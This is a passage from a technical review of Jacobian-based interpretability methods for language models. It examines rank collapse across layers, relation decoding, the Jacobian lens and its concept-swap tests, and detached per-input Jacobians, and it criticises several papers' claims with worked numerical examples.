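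|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 88 | 97.8% |
| 0.9 | 223 | 94.6% |
| 1 (symmetric) | 4,096 | 0% |

(The formula does not apply at τ = 1, so the last row follows from symmetry.) A share of "about 98%" would fit any correlation from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. Trained Jacobians do not have independent entries, so the formula does not model them, but it shows that a matrix of this size has a large share of complex eigenvalues by default. Fernando and Guitchounts give no separate share for untrained OLMo, which would have been the natural control.

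The size of the rotations would be more informative, since the eigenvalues 1 ± 0.01i, for example, are complex but correspond to a rotation of only 0.6 degrees. An SVD retains the rotation in its singular vectors, although the singular values alone omit it. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest otherwise when they call the rotation invisible to earlier analyses.

### The collapse of rank over depth

To follow a small change through the whole model, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers:

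P = J₃₁ · J₃₀ · … · J₀

The Jacobian of Llama's last layer alone has an effective rank of about 436. The rank falls as earlier layers are included, reaching 6.7 for the product of all the layers' Jacobians. Gemma's full product has an effective rank of 5.9. OLMo's has an effective rank of about 326 before training and 42 after, so the researchers attribute the collapse in rank to training.

They describe OLMo's fall in effective rank as two orders of magnitude, but the fall from 326 in the untrained product to 42 in the trained one is only about eightfold. The ratio is that large only if the trained product is compared with a single untrained layer, which has an effective rank of about 4,006. The true value for the untrained product may be far above 326, because they kept only the 512 largest singular values at each multiplication for the OLMo and Llama products, so no effective rank could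 exceed 512. A higher untrained value would strengthen the case that training causes the fall.

They do not state which Jacobians they multiplied, but they probably used the mean ones, since they give one rank per starting layer with no spread over passages. Their later Schur test, which they say uses mean Jacobians, also supports this. With the matrices unmodified, it gives 5.92 for Gemma, the same as the main analysis. Llama's two values are close, at 7.1 and 6.7. OLMo's differ more (55.5 and about 42), perhaps because the two analyses multiply in opposite directions and so discard different singular values.

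A product of mean Jacobians is not the mean Jacobian of the whole stack, and its rank need not resemble the rank for any input. If half of the inputs have the Jacobian [1 0; 0 1] and half have [1 0; 0 −1], each Jacobian has rank 2, but their mean, [1 0; 0 0], has rank 1. For other sets of inputs, the mean can have a higher rank than every individual Jacobian. Even for a single passage, the product would not be the derivative of a real run, because each recorded activation was computed by a layer with access to the full context, not by the previous layer in isolation.

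The missing context could also cause some of the collapse. A token that attends only to itself is like the first token in a text, which in many models acquires a massive activation at one early layer. If the isolated layers respond to ordinary tokens in the same way, a few directions would have huge singular values and the effective rank would drop. Fernando and Guitchounts find the steepest drop in the early layers and connect it to large eigenvalues there, but the correlation is weak (−0.33, p = 0.06). Repeating the calculation with context would show how much of the collapse remains.

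### Removing the non-normal part

Fernando and Guitchounts then asked whether the eigenvalues or the non-normal parts cause the collapse. They multiplied N, the non-normal part of every layer's Schur decomposition, by a factor c, so that every layer is normal at c = 0. They left Q and the eigenvalues unchanged and recomputed the rank of the full product.

| Effective rank of the full product | Llama | OLMo, final | Gemma |
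|---|---|---|---|
| N removed (c = 0) | 45.4 | 314 | 39.3 |
| N as trained (c = 1) | 7.1 | 55.5 | 5.9 |
| N doubled (c = 2) | 2.5 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| N replaced by random numbers of equal total size | 216 | 349 | not reported |
| N kept, Q replaced by a random rotation | 16.5 | 305 | not reported |

For untrained OLMo, the rank hardly changes with c. The paper concludes that the collapse is a property of the trained non-normal part, not of the eigenvalues.

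Some increase in effective rank at c = 0 is expected even if trained models have no special property. For example, the matrix [1 0; 10 1] has singular values of 10.1 and 0.1 and an effective rank of 1.001. Removing its non-normal part leaves the identity, which has rank 2. The singular values of a normal matrix are the magnitudes of its eigenvalues, which are usually more even than the singular values of a non-normal matrix with the same eigenvalues. The untrained model's effective rank barely changes because the model has little non-normality to remove.

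Replacing N with a Gaussian random matrix raised the rank, even though such a matrix is also strongly non-normal (its Henrici departure is about 0.71), so non-normality in general doesn't explain the collapse. The trained N must concentrate its effect in a few directions, while a random matrix spreads it over all of them. The eigenvalues also seem to matter, since Llama's rank without N is still only 45 out of a possible 512. In OLMo the collapse also depends on the trained Q, because replacing it with a random one brings the rank back to 305.

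As a check on the role of the skip connection, they repeated the test on the updates, scaling the N of R and then adding the identity back. But R and J have the same N, so with the same Q this produces the same matrices:

I + Q(Λ − I + cN)Q* = Q(Λ + cN)Q*

The near-identical results therefore cannot rule out the skip connection as a cause. Fernando and Guitchounts also ran all of these tests on products of matrices. They did not run a modified model on text, so the tests do not show that the model's predictions depend on non-normality.

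### What a few sensitive directions imply

If the product described a real run, a small random change to the last token's starting vector would produce a change at the final layer that lies mostly in about seven directions. This would be useful for studying how noise spreads through a model.

Fernando and Guitchounts go further, saying that "only about seven survive end-to-end" and that this limits how many independent features a single forward pass can carry from the first layer to the output. Neither statement follows from the effective rank, which depends on the relative sizes of the singular values. If a matrix multiplies seven directions by 1,000 and leaves the other 4,089 unchanged, its effective rank is 7.1, but it is invertible, so one could recover the entire input from the output.

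A Jacobian also measures sensitivity to small changes, but a language model's input tokens come from a fixed set. A function could be flat around every token's vector and still send each token to a different output. Its Jacobian would then be zero at every input, even though the output would identify the token perfectly. A single direction can also carry many distinguishable values.

The argument also leaves out earlier tokens. Attention adds information from them to the last token's residual stream at each layer, and the product contains no term for it. Different inputs could also depend on different sets of seven directions, in which case the model would use many more than seven in total.

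The effective rank of a Jacobian gives every input direction equal weight, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose a layer multiplies x by 100 and leaves y unchanged, while activations have a standard deviation of 0.001 along x and 1 along y. The Jacobian has an effective rank of almost exactly 1, with x as its dominant direction, but x accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the output. To find which directions account for most of the variation in the output on real inputs, one has to combine the Jacobian with the spread of the activations.

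Fernando and Guitchounts cite low ranks in other studies as independent support, but the agreement is less close than they suggest. The matrices that Fu and colleagues fitted lose rank in the middle layers and then regain it. Jacobs and colleagues counted directions among the updates of many image tokens. Golden's low stable ranks come from detached Jacobians, which do not measure sensitivity.

### The Local Interaction Basis

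Fernando and Guitchounts related Jacobians to activation statistics in one experiment. They grouped coordinates whose activations are correlated, then tested whether coordinates with links to several groups have a larger effect on the next layer. In the final OLMo checkpoint, these coordinates had a larger effect at 24 of 32 layers, with a median difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. In untrained OLMo, they didn't have a larger effect at any layer. In Gemma, they had a larger effect at 4 of 42 layers and a smaller effect at 13.

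Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, had already built a method that combines the two kinds of information. They wanted new axes for the activations such that each axis matters to later layers and influences only a few axes in the next one. The method has four steps:

1. At each layer, centre the activations, rotate them to their principal components, drop directions with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to variance 1.
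2. Starting from the last layer and working backwards, compute the Jacobian from these rescaled coordinates to the next layer's new axes, for every input in the dataset.
3. Stack all the Jacobians into one tall matrix and take its SVD. The right singular vectors become the new axes.
4. Drop axes with singular values near zero, and scale the others by their singular values.

Rescaling in the first step means that a unit change in any direction is equally typical of the data, so the example with standard deviations of 0.001 and 1 would cause no trouble. Stacking also avoids the cancellation that affects a mean Jacobian. If S is the stacked matrix, then

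SᵀS = Σ J(h)ᵀJ(h)

so the new axes are the eigenvectors of the averaged JᵀJ. Bushnaq and colleagues note that for a single input, the SVD gives the sparsest possible interactions between layers. For a whole dataset they call it a guess. The Jacobians for transformers also include the influence of each token on the others, with a random approximation to reduce the cost.

They compared the new basis with plain principal components by deleting interactions between axes and measuring how many the network needs. The first test used five one-layer transformers they had trained to add numbers modulo 113. Over all five models, the middle layers contained about 14 irrelevant directions in the principal components and only 3 in the new basis. The new basis needed fewer interactions across the attention part in all five models, but across the MLP in only three.

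The clearest success was a small image classifier with two hidden layers of 60 units. The new basis needed fewer interactions at every layer in all five training runs. In the run described in detail, 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of its original value. The method also found a single direction per layer that separates animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several directions. Setting the activation along this single direction to its average for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, so the network uses it to distinguish animals from vehicles.

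The advantage mostly disappeared on language models. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could delete 80% to 95% of the interactions in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis was only slightly and inconsistently better. In TinyStories-1M, which has one million parameters, interactions in the attention and MLP parts were consistently sparser in the new basis. But they judged that even an equal improvement in GPT-2 would not have made the model much easier to interpret. They suspect the method fails because language models represent more features than they have dimensions, in which case no set of perpendicular axes could separate the features.

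The first four axes in the middle of GPT-2 mostly encode a token's position in the text. The first marks whether the token is at the start, where activation vectors are unusually long and strongly affect the normalisation. The most influential directions in a language model may therefore have little to do with meaning. Fernando and Guitchounts do not identify what Llama's seven directions represent, so position or activation length could account for some of them.

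## Averaged Jacobians from a layer to the model's output

The product of single-layer mean Jacobians can differ greatly from the mean Jacobian of the whole stack, and the products in the previous section also leave out the context. Differentiating the final activation directly with respect to an earlier one on real prompts, then averaging, avoids both problems. Researchers first did this for prompts about the same kind of fact, which let them test whether the average predicts new cases. The Jacobian lens applies the same idea to general text.

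### Relation decoding from eight examples

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied facts that link a subject to an object, such as Miles Davis to the trumpet in the relation "plays the instrument". Let s be the activation at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and let F(s) be the final activation from which the model predicts the object. For each relation, they took eight example subjects sᵢ, computed the Jacobian Jᵢ of F at each one, and averaged:

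W = mean(Jᵢ), b = mean(F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

For a new subject, they predicted

F(s) ≈ βWs + b

where β is a scale factor that stays the same for all relations in a model. They then decoded the prediction and checked whether its top token matched the model's own. They call the share of matches faithfulness. No Jacobian from the new subject enters the calculation, so this tests directly whether an average predicts individual cases.

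The dataset had 47 relations and over 10,000 facts, and the evaluation used only the facts the model answered correctly. The main model was GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the model's answer for a majority of subjects. Faithfulness averaged 59% over all relations. It was 93% for the superlatives of adjectives, about 85% for capital cities and 78% for athletes' sports, but only 41% to 46% for people's occupations.

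The linear methods failed most clearly on the relation between companies and their CEOs. GPT-J named the right CEO for 69 companies, but no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness. Most of the relations with the lowest faithfulness have names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these sets of answers may be too large to encode linearly at a single layer.

The mean Jacobian did better than the identity matrix, a constant shift, and a regression fitted to the same eight examples. The comparison puts regression at a disadvantage, because eight examples give it only eight equations in 4,096 unknowns for each output coordinate, whereas each Jacobian is already a full matrix. The result shows that Jacobians need few examples, but a regression on thousands of subjects might do as well.

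Such a map can also recover an answer that the model doesn't give. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that repeat a falsehood, such as Oslo being the capital of England, before asking for the fact. GPT-J ranked the true answer first on only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. Applying the relation's map to the last mention of the subject put the true answer first on 54%.

### The slope between subjects

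Average faithfulness in GPT-J depended strongly on the scale factor β. It was 43% with β = 1, the plain first-order expansion, and 59% with β = 2.25, the chosen value. With β = 0, which leaves only the offset, it was 17%.

To find out why W needs scaling up, Hernandez and colleagues compared the change in F between two subjects with the change that W predicts. The actual change was on average 2.5 times the prediction for athletes' sports, 4.2 times for capital cities and 4.3 times for the birthplaces that a model associates with first names. The actual change obeys

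F(s₂) − F(s₁) = (average Jacobian on the line from s₁ to s₂) · (s₂ − s₁)

If the Jacobian were constant, the ratio would be 1. The function must therefore be steeper between the subjects than at the subjects themselves, as in the earlier example of tanh(10h) with two clusters of activations. So even relations with high faithfulness do not have a constant Jacobian. (Hernandez and colleagues also point to normalisation, which prevents changes in an activation's length from reaching the output.)

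Multiplying the subject's contribution by a single number, β, can correct much of this error because the top token depends on the balance between that contribution and the offset. Suppose the offset gives "guitar" a score of 2 and "trumpet" 0, while the term for Miles Davis gives "guitar" 0 and "trumpet" 1. The top token is "guitar" at β = 1 and "trumpet" at β = 3. A map with the wrong slope can therefore still give the right token, which is an easier test than predicting the final activation.

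### What the matrix and the offset contribute

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the measurement on OLMo 3 7B with the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities. Faithfulness ranged from 87.5% for capital cities to 7.5% for people's fathers. These figures are probably optimistic, because the team chose the layer and β using the same subjects it scored, and those subjects included the examples used to fit the map. Some high scores also mean little, such as the one for people's universities, where the model's first token was just "University" for 54 of 91 people.

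They then separated the offset from the subject term, βWs. For each pair of relations, they combined each relation's offset with the other's subject term. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Relation | Subjects | Own subject term | Subject term from paired relation | Offset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Country's largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
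| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The replacement made little difference in three of the four relations. The offset therefore carries most of the information about which relation the prompt asks for, and the matrix mainly passes on information about the subject. (All 22 countries have a capital that is not their largest city. The model itself answered every question about them correctly, so the linear map missed almost half.)

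If the matrix is not specific to the relation, we should be able to compute a useful one without using any relation. Rohweder and colleagues averaged Jacobians over entities of one type, such as countries, in the prompt "{} is known for". They applied the resulting "entity lens" to each subject and recorded how highly the model's answer ranked in the output. Across the 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. They conclude that whether a relation is linearly decodable depends largely on what the subject's activation already contains.

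The Jacobian may not be essential for predicting faithfulness. In two of the seven models tested, GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, the logit lens, which uses no Jacobian, predicted it better than the entity lens did. The entity lens is much better at predicting which relations are decodable than which individual facts are. Within a relation, the correlation between its ranking of an answer and the relation map's had a median of only 0.24 and ranged from −0.40 to 0.66. The paper attributes this partly to ambiguous names. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing.

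### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It has no relation and no offset. For each layer ℓ, they compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average covers 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text, every source position t, and every target position t′ from t onwards. Later positions are included because attention carries information forward, so an activation can influence words that the model produces much later. The readout of an activation h is

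softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's final normalisation, W_U is the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a **lens vector**, a direction at layer ℓ that belongs to one token. Apart from the effect of the normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of h with its lens vector.

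J_ℓ averages over later target positions as well as the same position, so J_ℓ h is not a prediction of the final activation at the same position. At the last layer, for example, the Jacobian is the identity for t′ = t and zero for all later positions. A 64-token prompt has 2,080 pairs with t′ ≥ t, and only 64 of them have t′ = t. If all pairs count equally, the mean Jacobian is about 0.03 times the identity. The normalisation removes this factor, so the readout is still correct, but the lens matrix differs from the best linear predictor of the final activation by more than the missing offset.

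Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many prompts to isolate the model's general disposition to say a word. Suppose an activation represents a spider. In a prompt that asks for a number of legs, the Jacobian includes a push towards "8", and in a prompt about housework, perhaps a push towards "web". These effects should mostly cancel in the average, while the tendency to say "spider" recurs across prompts.

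### Checks on the readout

Gurnee and colleagues tested three variations: changing the number of prompts, counting only effects on the current position, and freezing the attention weights while differentiating. They report that their qualitative results held in all three. This supports the readouts, although two quite different matrices can produce similar lists of top tokens.

They also compared the Jacobian lens with the earlier logit lens and tuned lens. The Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers. At earlier layers, the Jacobian lens recovers readable content where the logit lens doesn't, but they still find the logit lens useful and say it captures much of the same structure. On prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the model's answer, which is a natural result of training it to match the final prediction.

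In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens gives noisy and mostly uninterpretable readouts. The scores there show no sharp peaks on particular tokens, and the lens vectors occupy a small part of the activation space. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether they do contain such content but the averaged Jacobian doesn't capture it. Yan and colleagues found that the lens's errors grow with distance from the final layer, which fits the second explanation.

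Another of their experiments suggests why the lens might fail there. They replaced the input vector of a country's name with a blend of two countries' vectors,

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". At each layer, they measured how far along the line between the two unblended activations the blended one lay. If the layers up to that point acted on the blended vector as a matrix with an offset, this position would equal α. In early layers it roughly did. From about 38% of the model's depth, the activation instead stayed near one country or the other and switched sharply between them at a threshold.

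The map from the input to the middle layers is therefore strongly nonlinear between two countries. Real text contains only unblended names, and at those points a small change in α has almost no effect. A Jacobian that starts before the switch would then be close to zero along the direction that distinguishes the two countries, however large the effect of moving further in that direction. This could explain some of the noise in early readouts, and it resembles the underestimated slopes in relation decoding.

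### Swapping lens coordinates

To test whether models use the lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside an activation. For a source token with lens vector v_s and a target token with lens vector v_t, let V = [v_s v_t]. They computed the coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, and replaced h with

h + V(swap(c) − c)

where swap exchanges the two entries of c. If the activation contains 3v_s and no v_t, it afterwards contains 3v_t and no v_s, and everything perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. The model's own layers then process the changed activation.

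One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in the lens readout at middle layers although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After a swap of "spider" for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 6 instead of 8. Larger tests gave these success rates:

| Test | Criterion | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Name an item the model has chosen from a category | New item among the top five tokens | 88% |
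| Two-step questions, 50 prompts | Matching answer ranked first | 54% (Haiku 4.5), 70% (Sonnet 4.5), 70% (Opus 4.5) |
| Facts about a country, month, animal or number, 192 trials | Matching answer ranked first | 40% |
| The same trials with a swap of double strength | Matching answer ranked first | 53% |

In the last two tests, swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They also worked better when the original concept's lens vector was more closely aligned with the activation before the swap.

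Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer, and that swapping the "spider" vector doesn't work just because the vector contains some of "8" and so changes the answer directly.

As a further control, Gurnee and colleagues found concept directions without using the lens. They averaged the activations from prompts that imply the same concept, subtracted the average over all concepts, and split the result into a combination of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part usually held only 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping the lens part changed the answer on 61% of 90 two-step prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values,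 the success rate fell to 6%. The lens therefore identifies directions that influence these answers far more than their share of the variance would suggest.

### Useful directions and linear layers

These success rates do not measure whether the later layers are linear. A lookup table that maps "spider" to 8 and "ant" to 6 would pass the swap test, even though it is not linear. A test of linearity would compare the actual change in the final activation with the change that J_ℓ predicts.

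The spider example is evidence against treating J_ℓ as a literal model of the later layers. Adding the lens vector for "ant" should, on average over contexts, make the model more likely to output "ant", but in this prompt it makes the model output "6". Gurnee and colleagues would expect this, because they intend to average out how the model uses a concept in a particular context. The lens can therefore describe an activation's content correctly and still predict the wrong output.

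Other experiments show that the effect of a direction depends strongly on the prompt, whereas a constant Jacobian would produce the same effect on every prompt. For Spanish passages, swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. When the model had to continue the text, the same swap had almost no effect, and the model kept writing in Spanish.

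Relation decoding shows a similar gap between editing and prediction. To change a model's answer from o to o′, Hernandez and colleagues added W⁺(F(s′) − F(s)) to the subject's activation, where s′ is a subject whose answer is o′ and W⁺ is a low-rank pseudoinverse. These edits succeeded 81% of the time on average on GPT-J, compared with 59% faithfulness for prediction. An edit only has to move the activation far enough in a suitable direction for the real layers to produce the new answer, while a prediction has to reproduce what those layers do.

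Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. They interpret this as evidence that many parts of the model read these vectors. However, each Jacobian in the average contains the next layer's Jacobian as a factor, so lens vectors tend to lean towards directions that the next layer amplifies. Part of the measured amplification therefore follows from how the lens is built.

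For example, suppose a layer stretches one of 100 perpendicular directions tenfold and leaves the others alone. A random direction typically grows by a factor of 1.4. A lens vector is made by multiplying an output direction by the layer's transposed matrix. Doing this to a random output direction gives an input direction that typically grows by a factor of 7. So any directions built this way should show some extra amplification, whether or not they correspond to words.

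### Singular values in Gemma-2-2B

Other groups have since computed averaged Jacobians for open models. Apart from the error analysis by Yan and colleagues, they have mostly used the matrix for new purposes, so their work does not independently replicate the swap results.

In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) examined the singular values of the averaged Jacobian at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers and a 2,304-dimensional residual stream. They estimated the matrix from 1,000 prompts of at most 64 tokens. The singular values fall rapidly, so on average a few input directions have most of the influence on the output. They call the leading 1,536 input directions "live" and the other 768 "quiet".

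They used this split to train sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The aim is for each dictionary direction to represent one recognisable concept. Before training, they projected the activations onto the live directions:

h_live = V_live V_liveᵀ h

On SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, the projected activations did better than the originals when used without an autoencoder. With Noroozi and colleagues' new autoencoder, the projection helped slightly when very few features were allowed and didn't seem to help when more were allowed. Results on a second benchmark were more variable.

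Discarding quiet directions therefore helps only modestly, and the "live" space still contains two thirds of all directions. Noroozi and colleagues caution that quiet directions may still matter in some contexts. Some may have strong effects that cancel in the mean Jacobian, and averaging JᵀJ would reveal these effects.

### Lens vectors as a state for reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting makes a language model write out intermediate steps and read them back. Some newer methods pass an activation from one step to the next instead of text. In July 2026, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *J-CoT*, proposed passing a list of coefficients over lens vectors. They normalise the lens vectors of a layer to length 1, place them in the columns of a matrix D, and find the coefficients a ≥ 0 that minimise

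½‖h − Da‖² + λ₁ Σaᵢ + ½λ₂ Σaᵢ²

The first penalty drives many coefficients to zero, and the second stabilises the solution when lens vectors overlap. Each coefficient belongs to a token, so the same list can be interpreted at every layer. In each cycle, the method extracts coefficients at a later layer, uses them to build a vector from an earlier layer's lens vectors, and adds that vector to the activations at a few extra positions after the prompt. The layers in between then run as usual.

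A version without additional training matched or exceeded the best competing method of this kind on every benchmark. Another version, which trains a gate and the extra positions' starting vectors but leaves the model's weights unchanged, did best overall on mathematics, science, coding and path-finding tasks. These results suggest that lens vectors can carry useful information between steps.

The method doesn't need the layers to be linear. It translates between two layers by keeping the coefficients and changing the lens vectors, while the model's nonlinear layers still do the computation. Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the error after several translations. The bound depends on how accurately one can recover the coefficients from the vector they produce. That accuracy depends on the lens vectors and the extraction method, and it could be high even in a model with strongly nonlinear layers.

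## Linear maps computed for one input

A researcher studying a single prompt can compute a matrix from that prompt alone instead of using an average. The detached Jacobian reproduces the model's output on the prompt, and the per-input Jacobian gives the change in output for small changes to the input. Neither is necessarily valid for other prompts. The less a matrix varies between inputs, the more we can learn from it about the layer in general, but almost nobody has measured this variation.

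### Freezing a model at one input

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, gives the journal version of the detached Jacobian. In many current transformers, every nonlinear operation has the form A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input. For one input x*, Golden fixes A at A(x*):

- **Normalisation** computes x / size(x). With the size fixed, this becomes x / size(x*), a multiplication by a constant.
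- **A gated MLP** computes Swish(Wx) ⊗ Zx, where W and Z are matrices and ⊗ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. With the first factor fixed, this becomes Swish(Wx*) ⊗ Zx, which is the matrix Z with each row rescaled by a constant.
- **Attention** computes Σ aⱼ(x) M xⱼ, a weighted sum over tokens. With the weights fixed at aⱼ(x*), each token's vector passes through a constant matrix.

The other operations are already linear, and in the models Golden chose they have no offsets. The whole model therefore reduces to one matrix per input token:

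y = Σ Jᵢ⁺ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is a token's starting vector and y is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. Computing the matrices for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B takes about ten seconds.

The relative error depends on numerical precision. It was about one in a thousand with 16-bit numbers, one in a million with 32-bit numbers (the figure in Golden's first version), and below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit numbers. Rounding error shrinks this way as precision increases, so the reproduction is exact apart from rounding. Golden tested versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2. The largest was a compressed Llama with 70 billion parameters.

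### The right output with the wrong response

A gated function of one variable shows what freezing leaves out:

f(x) = g(x) · x, with derivative f′(x) = g(x) + g′(x) · x

The detached matrix is g(x), so it lacks the second term. For Swish, g(x) and the true slope can have opposite signs. At x = −2, g is 0.12 but the true slope is −0.09, so as x increases, the frozen version rises while the true output falls.

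Normalisation has the reverse problem, because its derivative is correct but does not reproduce the output. For the vector (3, 4), the detached matrix is 0.283 times the identity, which gives the right output, (0.85, 1.13). The true Jacobian is [0.18 −0.14; −0.14 0.10], and it maps (3, 4) to zero. This is correct because lengthening the vector does not change the normalised output. If the detached matrix were used as a derivative, it would wrongly imply that doubling the input doubles the output. This helps explain why, in Golden's comparison, the ordinary Jacobian times the input was far from the model's output.

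Freezing the attention weights can remove a token's influence entirely. Suppose a head gives no weight to the current token and divides its attention between two earlier tokens that contribute 10 and −10. The weights are sigmoid(s) and 1 − sigmoid(s), where s depends on the current token's vector. At s = 0 the contributions cancel, and the output rises at a rate of 5 per unit of s. But the detached matrix for the current token is zero, because the head gives that token no weight. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) divides the exact attention Jacobian into gating, the part due to changes in the weights, and transport, the part with constant weights, which is all that the detached Jacobian contains.

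The detached matrix also depends on which terms are frozen. Suppose a unit multiplies its two inputs, and the input is (2, 3). Freezing the second input gives the matrix [3 0], and freezing the first gives [0 2]. Both reproduce the output, 6, but they attribute it to different inputs. The derivative, [3 2], approximates the effect of small changes but gives 12 when multiplied by the input. Golden freezes Swish(Wx) and leaves Zx free. Freezing Zx and the sigmoid inside Swish instead would give another exact matrix, in which W rather than Z multiplies the input.

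The ordinary Jacobian is the right tool for predicting a layer's response to a change in its input. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) tests its accuracy by adding multiples of a vector to a layer's input and comparing the layer's actual response with the prediction from 46 randomly selected Jacobians. For multiples below 0.1 in size, the error was about 5%. The error of a first-order expansion should shrink to zero as the change does, so if it stays at 5% for the smallest changes, some of it probably has another source, such as limited numerical precision.

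### Why exactness is not evidence of a common matrix

The toy layer from the first section has the detached matrix [1 0; 0 1] when x is negative and [1 0; 1 1] when x is positive. Each matrix is exact only for inputs with that sign of x. A transformer's matrices vary more because its frozen factors change continuously with the input and depend on every token in the context, so the matrices must be recomputed for every sequence.

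Golden builds on work by Mohan and colleagues on image-denoising networks with ReLU activations and no offsets. In those networks, multiplying the input by the ordinary Jacobian reproduces the output, and the same matrix works for all nearby images that switch on the same units. A transformer has no such regions, so "pointwise" linear, the term in the later version of Golden's paper, is more accurate than "locally linear", the term in the first. He expects the matrix to be very different even a short distance away, but argues that this matters less for language models because their starting vectors come from a fixed vocabulary. That argument is reasonable for the starting vectors, but activations in the middle layers take new values in every context, and researchers often edit them.

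### Decoded singular vectors and stable rank

Golden takes the SVD of each token's matrix and decodes the singular vectors into words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions decode to candidate next words such as "most" and "first", while the input directions decode to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and some unrelated words.

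The matrices are also close to rank one. Across 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A stable rank of 1.01 means that the squares of the smaller singular values add up to 1% of the square of the largest. Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces.

Neither result is strong evidence about the model's computation, because the reproducing matrix g hᵀ/‖h‖² from the first section, which one can build without looking inside the model, would have both properties. For a prompt of k tokens, it becomes

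Jᵢ = (y/k) xᵢᵀ / ‖xᵢ‖²

Each of these matrices has rank one. Its input direction decodes to the token itself, and its output direction decodes to the model's prediction. Low rank for each prompt doesn't limit how many directions the model uses across prompts, since each prompt can have its own.

Words that appear in neither the prompt nor the prediction are more informative. Llama 3.1 8B predicts "Golden" for the same prompt, and singular vectors from its middle layers decode to nearby places such as Oakland and Berkeley, which the trivial matrices would not produce. In early layers, the decoded words are unintelligible in all the models, as with the Jacobian lens.

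Golden also computes a matrix at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applies it to the starting vectors of another prompt, and blends the result into that prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continues "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden gives one example for each of three models and describes the results as a pilot. He considers this a validation of the matrix, but if the matrix is close to rank one, it turns almost any input into a multiple of the same output vector. The experiment would then be ordinary steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, and would not show that the matrix describes how the model processes the new prompt.

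### Coupling between layers and tokens

The coupling score of Aubry and colleagues compares the strongest directions of two per-input Jacobians of the layer update, J and J′. If U′ and V′ hold the top K output and input singular vectors of J′, and the diagonal matrix S holds the top K singular values of J, then

A = U′ᵀ J V′, coupling = 1 − ‖A − S‖ / Σs

where Σs is the sum of those singular values. If the two Jacobians have the same leading singular vectors, A equals S and the coupling is 1. In the simplest case, where J has only one nonzero singular value and K = 1, the coupling is the cosine between the two output vectors times the cosine between the two input vectors.

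The plots show A for pairs of layers from 9 to 16, at the last token of the prompt "What is the capital of France? The capital is". In trained models the diagonal of A stands out clearly, so different layers amplify similar input directions and write to similar output directions. In untrained models the diagonal stands out only when a layer is compared with itself. In the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, coupling was low at the start of training and rose throughout, most strongly between adjacent layers.

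The coupling score is harder to interpret than the plots because, with the formula as printed, its chance level is not zero. If two Jacobians have unrelated directions, A is nearly zero and the score is about 1 − √(Σs²)/Σs. This is close to 0 if one singular value dominates, but 0.68 if there are ten equal singular values. Training could therefore raise the score just by making the singular values more even.

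The same issue affects the correlation with benchmark scores. Across their collection of language models, average coupling predicted benchmark scores with an R² of 0.8. Here K was a tenth of the model's dimension, so if the singular values were equal, the chance level of coupling would be 0.89 in a model with 768 dimensions and 0.97 in one with 8,192. Wider models also tend to do better on benchmarks, so width could explain part of the correlation. It can't explain all of it, since Aubry and colleagues found that width correlates with the scores less strongly than coupling does. But differences in how even the singular values are could also contribute, and comparing each model's coupling with its own chance level would test this. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so they are not independent data points.

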